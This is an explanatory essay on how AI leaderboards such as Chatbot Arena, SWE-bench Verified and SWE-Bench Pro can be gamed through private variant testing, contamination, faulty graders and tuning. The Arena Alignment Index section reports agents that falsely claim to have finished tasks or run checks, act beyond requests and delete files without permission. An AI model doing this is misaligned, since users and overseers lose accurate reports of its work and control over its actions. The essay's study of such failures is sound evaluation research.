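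In the simulations, this method removed nearly all of the benefit, though some models could still gain up to about two places because copies change the other models' ratings. The method also makes the overall ranking more accurate if developers rank their own models correctly, since a developer usually knows that its new flagship is better than its old budget model. When developers made mistakes, the ranking was still more accurate than the current one in most simulations, and it became worse only when the mistakes were very large.

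Developers may not always want to rank their own models honestly. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, and can realistically lead only the open-weight ranking. If it truthfully ranks the closed model first and that model's rating is too low by chance, the correction will lower the open model's rating too. The company would do better to put the open model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each ranking, which makes honesty the developer's best strategy, although two models could then appear in a different order in different rankings. A second variant ignores the developer's ranking when there are enough votes to tell the models apart.

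A more serious weakness is that models arrive on Arena one at a time, so a developer could enter a copy, see how it does, then enter a new one and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet prevent this. Arena would probably have to limit how often developers can change their rankings.

You-Rank-We-Rank also doesn't correct for style. If the developer's favourite model is very good at pleasing voters, the corrected rating will still reflect that.

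### Style, length and accuracy

Users who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so it is natural to judge responses by appearance. A long, well-organised response looks as though more work went into it. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It concluded that users vote for confident, nicely formatted answers over correct ones. In one example, about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer included an invented line of dialogue.

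That figure is hard to interpret. Two people voting by coin toss would disagree half the time, so 52% disagreement could mean that Arena votes were worthless by Surge AI's standards. It could also mean that many of the battles were between two good answers, where sensible people could disagree about half the time. Surge AI sells careful human judgements, so it has a commercial reason to criticise casual ones.

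Arena has a correction called style control, which adjusts ratings for features such as the length of an answer. The general idea is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = Rᵢ − Rⱼ + γ × (difference in length)

R is the logarithm of a model's strength, and γ measures how much voters favour longer answers in general. If a model wins mainly because its answers are long, the formula attributes those wins to length and gives the model a lower R. However, an answer may be longer because it includes something useful, and the correction would then penalise the useful part too. The correction also covers only the features that Arena includes, so a developer can look for others that win votes.

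In July 2026, Arena added a more direct measure. It took a random sample of battles, split the answers into individual factual claims, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim was true. In each battle, the answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. The standard ranking still leaves factuality out, but users can choose one that combines it with votes, with a default weight of 25% on factuality and 75% on votes.

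The audit covered more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. In the main text arena, 87% of claims were true. Models that got more votes tended to be only slightly more factual, and Arena describes votes and factuality as "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Models from OpenAI and Grok's developer gained or stayed level, while those from Anthropic and Google stayed level or fell.

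Changes over time are more relevant to whether competition lowers quality. Nearly every developer's models have become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's also became steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's stayed about as factual over the past year. So developers have raised the metric that Arena ranks much more reliably than accuracy, although there is little sign of a general fall in accuracy. The audit can't show that the leaderboard caused this, since developers also want to please paying customers, who may have the same tastes as Arena's voters.

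On this measure, an answer with 19 true claims and one false one can lose to an answer with a single true claim, although many users would learn more from the first. If only one answer makes any claims, the battle counts as a tie if they are true and a loss for that answer if they are false. A model can therefore protect its factuality score by saying very little. Arena expects such a model to lose votes because people dislike unhelpful answers, which is a good reason to keep both the votes and the factuality score.

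Flattery is harder to detect. The audit covers only objective claims that an agent can check on the web, so it would exclude a sentence such as "Your business plan is excellent". Style control would not adjust for flattery either, unless it made the answer longer. People plausibly vote for answers that praise or agree with them, but neither Surge AI's check nor Arena's audit separates flattery from other reasons for a vote.

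AI judges, like human voters, are biased. Arena found that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. It still introduced provisional AI ratings in July 2026 to score new models while human votes accumulate. Arena describes these ratings as calibrated, and they matter less once enough people have voted.

### What a high rank is worth

Consumers, investors and technology companies treat Arena's rankings as a credible sign of quality, according to Hays and colleagues. The Next Web (2026) calls the leaderboard the "de facto scorecard" for leading AI models. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers or how much investment a company gains by moving up a place, but developers test dozens of variants, so they presumably expect some benefit.

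Arena's founders turned the project into a company in April 2025. That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed reports based on users' feedback. The company raised $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports. Its annualised revenue grew from $30 million to more than $100 million over the same period.

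Much of this money comes from the companies Arena ranks, which is a conflict of interest. Sacra, an investment research firm, says AI developers can pay to test unreleased models on the same platform that produces the public rankings. Singh and colleagues objected to this private testing, and Arena now has a financial reason to encourage it. There is no evidence that paying customers get better ratings for the same votes, and Arena would lose most of its value if people stopped trusting it. But a developer that can afford more tests will still have more variants to choose from. In December 2025, Arena released the software that calculates its rankings, which lets outsiders check the statistics but not which models a developer tried and dropped.

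Arena also ranks AI agents, which can search the web, run commands and edit files, on longer tasks that users give them. These rankings depend not only on votes but partly on what happens during the sessions, such as whether the user confirms that the task succeeded or has to correct the agent. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, drew on more than a million sessions and put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, 107 points ahead of the next model. A lead that large is much harder to attribute to chance than the gaps of a few points between neighbours in the chat ranking, though points on the two scales may not be equivalent.

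Along with its October funding, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks agents by whether they behave as users would want. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists three kinds of bad behaviour that the index covers. An agent may do things the user did not ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when it hasn't. Arena calls the last of these "deceptive completion".

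The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. OpenAI's models took several of the top places, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Arena reports that newer generations generally did better, but that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks.

Votes would be a poor way to find such failures. A user who reads that all the tests have passed is likely to be pleased, and may not discover until much later that the agent never ran them. The index is therefore closer to a separate measure of quality than anything in the original Arena. It still depends on Arena's ability to detect false claims, and a developer trying to raise an agent's score could train it to stop making them or to make ones that are harder to detect.

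## SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks with fixed answers

Arena's voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct. A benchmark with fixed answers avoids this problem because a computer checks every response the same way. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI models can fix bugs in real software, was the standard measure of progress in AI coding for about eighteen months. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, then advised everyone to stop using it.

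### How a task works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the bug. It never sees the tests used to judge its work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests, both of which the model must pass. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after, and checks that the fix has not broken anything else.

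One good task comes from the maths library SymPy, where a function crashed when a user typed in (2\*x)/(x-1). The bug report gives that input, and the test checks that the function now returns the right expression, so any correct repair will pass.

One bad task came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required the repaired code to display a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see, so even an excellent repair would almost certainly fail.

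OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and a serious objection from any one was enough to reject it, which eliminated 68.3%. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench.

These scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files and run commands. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A developer can therefore move far up the ranking without changing the model.

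### Rising scores and faulty tests

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

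The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a particular way of writing the fix. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another 18.8% of tasks had tests for behavior the description did not ask for. One SymPy task, for example, came from a fix for three problems, and its tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

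These faults make scores too low. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every issue as described but never guessed an unstated requirement would score about 84%.

Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, nevertheless scored 95% in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). It failed only about 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. A strong model can infer some unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and it may also have memorized them.

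A score can overstate ability because the answers were in the training data, because the developer trained the model on very similar tasks, or because the grader accepts work that doesn't solve the task. The evidence and remedies differ for each.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

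The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the requirements rather than remembered them. It may also have been able to fix the bugs as described, in which case memory only made up for bad tests. But an equally good model without those memories could have scored up to six points lower, which is more than enough to change the ranking.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some tasks. Given only one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so the test shows that contamination occurred but not how much it raised any model's score.

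### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train a model on very similar tasks. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some developers do this for SWE-bench. This suspicion is hard to check because the leading companies keep their training data secret.

The best recent measurement is from Singh and colleagues, who found that training a model on Chatbot Arena's prompts more than doubled its win rate on similar prompts.

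The closest evidence for coding is an older study, published in 2024 by Riddell, Ni and Cohan and cited by Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. They tested models on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the exercises most like the models' training data and on those least like it. Common exercises are probably easier too, which could explain some of the gap. Some of the most similar exercises may also have been copies of ones in the training data, so the study does not separate the effect of practice on similar exercises from contamination.

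Practice is also harder to object to than contamination, because it is not always tuning to the metric. A model that fixes thousands of bugs in Python projects may get better at fixing software in general, just as students learn from past exam papers.

### Graders that accept poor work

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review the models' repairs. They reviewed each repair as they would any proposed change to their project, without being told who or what had written it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers 95 tasks and five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

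The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automated tests. To account for strict reviewers, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than on the automated tests.

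The maintainers rejected many of these repairs for code quality, such as wordy code or code that did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the reported fault. The 24 points therefore overstate how often the tests passed a repair that didn't work. METR also notes that the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. But all of these rejections matter to a company that wants to know how much work a model will save.

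### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 276 come from start-ups' private code, and 858 are held back for later analysis. The public tasks use code with licences that Scale hoped would discourage AI developers from training on it. The tasks are also bigger, and the average fix changes 107 lines across four files.

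The best models solved about 23% of the public tasks at first. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

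Most of the fault categories it describes make a task unfairly hard, but some tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents identified this as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured both kinds of error on 30 tasks with an AI judge. As VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong repairs and rejected 24% of correct ones. If *s* is the share of tasks a model really solves, its expected score would then be

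score = 0.76 × s + 0.085 × (1 − s)

A model that really solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, and one that solves 80% would score about 62%. Graders like this overstate the scores of weak models, understate those of strong ones and make the differences between them look smaller. The rates can't apply to every model, though, because a perfect model would score only 76%, less than the top score of 80.3%. Newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements, or they may have memorised them. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI, when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, already warned of evidence that models had memorised parts of SWE-Bench Pro.

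Scale still publishes its ranking, with Muse Spark 1.1 first at 61.5%. That is well below 80.3%, partly because Scale lists different models and uses its own scaffolds. The ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did, after finding that some models had got credit for tasks they hadn't solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

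No single benchmark has taken over. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the nine tests in its main index. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論* describes a separate index of coding agents that combines Terminal-Bench with DeepSWE and a test of answering questions about code.

### Rigging a set of tests

An index that combines several tests should be harder to manipulate than a single test, because a developer would have to cheat on more tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many more. They treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training a model on a test's answers is like bribing a voter.

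Suppose an index averages five tests, and our model is ten points behind the leader:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Our model | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 70 |
| Our model after training on A's answers | 100 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 82 |

Training on test A alone is enough. The gap in the averages is 10 points across five tests, so the model needs to gain at least 5 × 10 = 50 points in total, and test A provides 60. Starting with the test where the model has most to gain, then adding the next until the total gain is at least the number of tests multiplied by the gap, always requires training on the fewest tests.

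A different rule, mean win rate, gives a model credit on each test for the share of models it equals or beats. Going from 40 to 100 on test A then counts only for the places the model gains on that test, so one huge improvement does less to make up for mediocre results on other tests.

Gordienko and colleagues applied four rules to two real sets of results, one covering 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and the other covering 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. For each model, they found the smallest number of tests it would have to train on to rank first.

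| Ranking rule | MMLU subjects needed, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Equalling or beating each rival on at least half the tests | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

*Figures are for the median model.*

The median model starts far from first place, so these figures overstate how hard cheating would be for a leading company. Under average scores, three of the 22 models on MMLU could come first by training on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only the model already in first place could. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could do so under average scores and about 22 under mean win rate.

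However, the calculation assumes that training on a test produces a perfect score without lowering scores on other tests, so real developers would probably gain less and need more tests. The researchers also prove that finding the smallest set of tests is NP-hard under mean win rate, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved both real cases exactly.

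Mean win rate also has a drawback, because adding or removing a third model can change the order of the other two. Partly for this reason, the HELM project, which had used mean win rate, chose average scores for a new ranking in 2025. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average, so a large gain on one heavily weighted test can move a model up its index.

### Luck at the top of the ranking

The top score tends to be too high even if nobody cheats. The 500 tasks are only a sample of the faults a model might have to repair, so a model that would solve 78% of all such faults will typically score nearly two points above or below that on any particular 500. The model in first place has usually had good luck, even if every developer enters only one model, as with the best of many private variants on Chatbot Arena.

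Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect from the results themselves. For SWE-bench Verified, their computer draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all the entries on those tasks. It then compares the winner's score on the drawn tasks with the same entry's score on all 500. After 5,000 draws, the correction for first place is

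√(268/500) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − its score on all 500)

The square root allows for the fact that luck matters more with fewer tasks.

Xu and colleagues used results from February 2026, when the leaderboard had 173 entries, each combining a model with a scaffold. Two entries, both using Claude Opus 4.5, shared first place with 79.2%. The estimated correction of 0.9 points lowers both to 78.3%. In the random draws, each of the two came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26% of the time. They put 13 entries in a leading group whose order the benchmark can't reliably determine. With a stricter standard of evidence, the group grows to 24.

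As a check, they split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half at random, chose the winner on one half and tested it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was 2.4 points too high on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7 points.

Xu and colleagues advise developers not to claim a record unless their lead is larger than the estimated effect of luck. On SWE-bench Verified that estimate is 0.9 points, which means a lead of at least five tasks. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, because the estimate is for the 2026 leaderboard and luck may have mattered less when fewer entries were near the top.

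A lead of 0.9 points is a minimum, though. If two models get different results on 10% of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.4 points. The leader would then need to be ahead by about 2.8 points, or 14 tasks, for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual level. The lead must be much larger on smaller benchmarks. On two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, the correction for first place alone was 3.1 and 3.9 points. Halving the effect of luck takes about four times as many tasks.

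### Evidence of real progress

Models have become much better at programming, even though their scores are unreliable. In METR's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, produced 30 repairs that passed the automated tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, produced 63. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose, but about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. METR considers this only weak evidence that real progress was slower, because the difference depends on which models are compared. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures changed from repairs that failed the tests to repairs that passed but had poor code quality. Code quality then improved between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

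Newer benchmarks show large gains as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 had already reached 88.6%, so Fable 5's 95% looks like a modest improvement. An old benchmark can hide progress among the best models because their scores have little room left to rise.

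The same article also gives an example that isn't from a benchmark. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 for a migration in a codebase of 50 million lines. The migration took a day, and Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months.

The tasks have also grown larger. The human repairs in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified changed about 17 lines on average, and GPT-4o could solve a third of that benchmark in 2024. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested models on 100 newly written tasks whose reference solutions change a median of 471 lines, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit. The scores are not directly comparable, since ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, but memorising old repairs could not plausibly explain this result. Companies would have wanted better programming models even without a leaderboard, so we can't conclude that leaderboards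 caused this progress.

### Fresh questions, private tests and audits

The simplest protection against contamination is to write new questions. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". It also tracks DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks Datacurve wrote from scratch. DeepSWE's graders check what the repaired program does rather than how the model wrote it. Pigott went further for nearly half of the tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, testing the graders on alternative solutions, lazy solutions and ones designed to fool them.

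New questions are expensive to write, so these benchmarks are small and luck matters more. With 100 tasks instead of 500, the correction for first place would be about 2.2 times as large if the models were equally close. Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE was not statistically significant. The questions also stop being new once a benchmark is public, because developers can train on them or write thousands like them. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that improving on a chosen measure is easier than knowing which measure to choose.

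Test questions stay useful for longer when they are kept private. Pigott released 24 tasks and held back 76. When Scale first tested its private tasks, GPT-5 scored 14.9% on them, compared with 23.1% on the public tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%, compared with 22.7%. The scores may have been lower because the models had not seen the private code, or because the companies' code was harder to work with.

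But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, and they have to trust the people who hold it. Branford and Kraft describe FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems that Epoch AI commissioned with OpenAI's money. The two companies kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, which it advertised partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Private tests can also be tiny. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies but has only ten tasks. Xu and colleagues also expect luck to affect private rankings just as much as public ones.

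Ganhotra wants benchmark makers to publish audits instead, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with the results of a manual review, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, the remaining uncertainty, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's audits fall short because OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task.

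The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI, the auditor, could benefit from discrediting a test that made its rivals look better. Entries using an Anthropic model shared first place at the time. However, OpenAI also reported contamination in its own models, and it later withdrew support for the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. An independent audit would still be more convincing, especially if it included enough detail for others to check.

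Even a careful audit can miss many faults. Three developers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and Epoch AI once estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks had errors. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16% of them. Publishing a full list of the unstated requirements could also help models trained on it pass the faulty tests. A benchmark maker could avoid this by removing those tasks from the ranking before publishing the list.

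## Whether findings about people carry over to AI developers

Experiments have measured how leaderboards affect students, walkers and contestants. Whether the results apply to AI developers depends on how easily a developer can raise its score without improving its model, and on how much work on the model it gives up to do so. An audit of a benchmark can find faulty tests and memorised answers, but it can't show how a developer divides its time between building a better model and tuning it to a test.

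### Rewarding one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right, because a reward can make people work harder and also change which tasks they work on.

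It matters whether the tasks help or hinder each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach advanced ones, rewarding test scores helps with both. If the two compete for the same hours, the employer should offer a smaller reward. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best reward for each extra unit of the measured task is

best reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the employer of one unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one unit of the unmeasured task, and *d* is how much of the unmeasured task the worker gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose an hour of teaching for the test is worth £30, an hour of other teaching is worth £40, and each extra hour of teaching for the test displaces half an hour of other teaching. The best reward is then 30 − 40 × 0.5 = £10. If other teaching were worth £60 an hour, the best reward would be zero.

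Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder who hurries may neglect details that are hard to write into a contract, so a fixed price can be better. This assumes that builders will do some careful work without a bonus.

The owner of an AI leaderboard can't simply reduce the reward, because most of it comes from customers, investors and publicity. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by making a competing task less rewarding. For a leaderboard, that means making it harder to gain points by tuning.

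### A model of real work and tuning

A small model can show when a reward for the score reduces real work. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A developer chooses an amount of real work, *t*, and an amount of tuning, *g*, to maximise

at + b(t + γg) − ½(t² + g²) − ktg

The other symbols mean the following:

- *a* is what the developer gains from a unit of real work apart from its effect on the score, for example from customers who notice that the model is better.
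- *b* is the reward for each point of score. The score itself is t + γg.
- γ is the number of points that a unit of tuning adds. A unit of real work adds one.
- ½(t² + g²) is the cost of the two activities, which rises faster the more the developer does of each.
- *k*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much each activity gets in the way of the other. It is 0 if separate teams do them with separate budgets, and close to 1 if they need the same people and computers.

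If the developer does some of both, the last unit of each activity must bring in exactly what it costs:

a + b = t + kg

γb = g + kt

The second equation gives g = γb − kt. Putting that into the first and rearranging gives

t = (a + b(1 − kγ)) / (1 − k²)

The denominator is positive, so the effect of raising the reward *b* has the same sign as 1 − kγ. A larger reward increases real work if kγ is below 1 and reduces it if kγ is above 1.

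When the reward is small, tuning may not be worthwhile. The developer then sets *g* to zero and does a + b units of real work, so a larger reward always helps. If γ is greater than *k*, tuning starts once *b* exceeds ka/(γ − k).

With a = 1 and k = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for score (b) | Real work if γ = 1 | Score if γ = 1 | Real work if γ = 3 | Tuning if γ = 3 | Score if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
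| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 8.67 |

*If γ = 1, the developer does no tuning at any of these rewards.*

When tuning adds only one point per unit, real work doubles as the reward goes from 0 to 1. When tuning adds three points, real work rises slightly, then falls to a third below its starting level, while the score goes from 1 to 8.67. Somebody who saw only the scores would think the second developer had improved its model far more.

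An inflated score doesn't prove that quality fell, though. If *k* is 0, the developer does a + b units of real work no matter how much it tunes. The score is then misleading, but users still get a better model than they would have without the reward.

The model leaves out rivals and luck. It also treats tuning as useless to users, although practice on test-like tasks can improve a model.

### A game between a benchmark's designer and developers

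*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes a game between a benchmark's designer and rival developers. The designer first decides how to test the models, and the developers then decide how much to tune them. Each model has a fixed underlying quality, which the developers know and the designer doesn't. Each developer pays for its own tuning and receives a reward that depends on its rank.

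They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. They prove that if one exists, no developer tunes and the models are ranked in the right order. The worst model comes last in any equilibrium, so its developer saves money by not tuning. The next-worst model then stays ahead of it without tuning, so its developer stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each model up to the top.

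But if nobody tunes, a developer may be able to overtake the model ranked just above its own for less than the higher place is worth, in which case there is no equilibrium.

For example, one developer's models would score 80 without tuning and another's would score 79. First place is worth 10, and each point gained by tuning costs 2. The second developer spends 4 to reach 81, and the leader spends 4 to reach 82. They tune their next models to 83 and 84, at a cost of 8 each. Reaching 85 would cost the second developer 12, more than first place is worth, so it doesn't tune the model after that. The leader then has no reason to tune either, and the second developer can again take first place for 4.

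The proof applies to developers who each choose a fixed amount of tuning, so it doesn't rule out a stable pattern in which they choose at random. Even when a ranking is correct, the competition behind it can waste a lot of time. An article in Education Next gives the example of schools that all spend three weeks preparing for a test. Their scores may still reflect true differences in achievement, but every student has lost three weeks of lessons.

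Chen and colleagues propose that the benchmark's designer train every model on the same test-like examples before testing it, which they call tune-before-test. Further training then makes less difference, so overtaking a rival takes more of it. They tried this with five sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Without the shared training, 18 extra steps would be enough to change the ranking, compared with an estimated 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps. The larger figure is very uncertain because the researchers ran only 3,000 steps and extended the curves far beyond them.

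In the small model, tune-before-test lowers γ. It would be hard to apply to the leading commercial models because their owners would have to let the benchmark's designer train them. It also takes computing time and may favor models that learn quickly from examples over ones that are already good at the task.

This game treats quality as fixed, so it can't show whether a leaderboard encourages developers to build better models. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) analyses contests in which people can do both creative work, which benefits skilled contestants more, and mechanical work, such as automatically trying many settings. Competition leads the weakest contestants to add only mechanical work, while stronger ones also do more creative work.

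In Chen and colleagues' game, a large gap between the rewards for neighbouring places makes developers race to tune their models. Qiu and colleagues find that larger gaps between prizes lead more contestants to do creative work. These results are compatible because the developers in Chen and colleagues' game can spend money only on tuning. Large gaps are therefore more likely to encourage tuning when developers have run out of affordable ways to improve their models.

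Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to count the techniques in 1,355 publicly shared Kaggle scripts from contests held before ChatGPT. Experts used an average of 1.9 creative techniques, while other contestants used 0.9. Within the same contest, the two groups used about the same number of mechanical techniques. Among non-experts, each extra creative technique was associated with a final score 0.86 percentage points higher, compared with 0.05 for each mechanical technique.

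This suggests that routine work did not earn many points in those contests. However, few contestants shared their code, and a stronger language model agreed with only 63% of the labels for creative techniques. Everyone in the data was competing, so the study can't show whether competition changed how anybody worked. Mechanical work isn't always tuning, since filling in missing data can make a model more useful. Qiu and colleagues expect AI to make mechanical work much more productive, in which case contestants today may gain more from it.

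### How developers differ from students and walkers

For most people on a step leaderboard, γ is low, because walking is easier than shaking a tracker for an hour. On Duolingo, γ can be high. If repeating old lessons earns five times as many points an hour as learning new material, and each hour of repetition replaces an hour of learning, *k* is close to 1 and kγ is about 5. AI developers differ from both groups in several ways that affect these numbers.

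The volunteers who tagged paintings and the students in the prediction contests had little money to gain. A high rank may be worth far more to an AI company, which would make *b* larger. The volunteers had little reason to look for shortcuts, so the finding that a leaderboard produced more tags of about the same quality is weak evidence about developers.

Money can also lower *k*, because a rich company can hire a second team to do the tuning, while students have only so many free hours. But even the richest companies have a limited number of top researchers and computers, so tuning probably still takes some of them away from real work.

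AI developers can retry more freely than walkers or students. A walker can't redo a day and keep the better total, and in the microeconomics trial, every failed attempt lowered a student's score. A developer can privately run a public benchmark on hundreds of versions of its model and learn which changes raise the score. These repeated attempts increase γ.

Repeated submissions rarely inflated Kaggle's public scores by much, but this is also weak evidence about AI developers, because they can publish scores on open tests without a hidden test to check them.

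**Access to test data.** A leaderboard raised the best score in the student prediction contests, where students could not look up the answers. A similar rise on a benchmark whose answers are online may come from models having memorized them. Developers face a temptation here that teachers have also faced. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

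*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English language models, treats contamination, or training on test data, as a game between developers. A developer that does it gains points over its rivals, but may make its model worse in general and risks being caught. The gain depends on how much more it contaminates its data than others do. If all developers do it equally, none gains an advantage, and all still risk a worse model and being caught. Each may still do it, because stopping alone would mean falling behind. The risk of being caught is probably smaller for companies that keep their training data secret.

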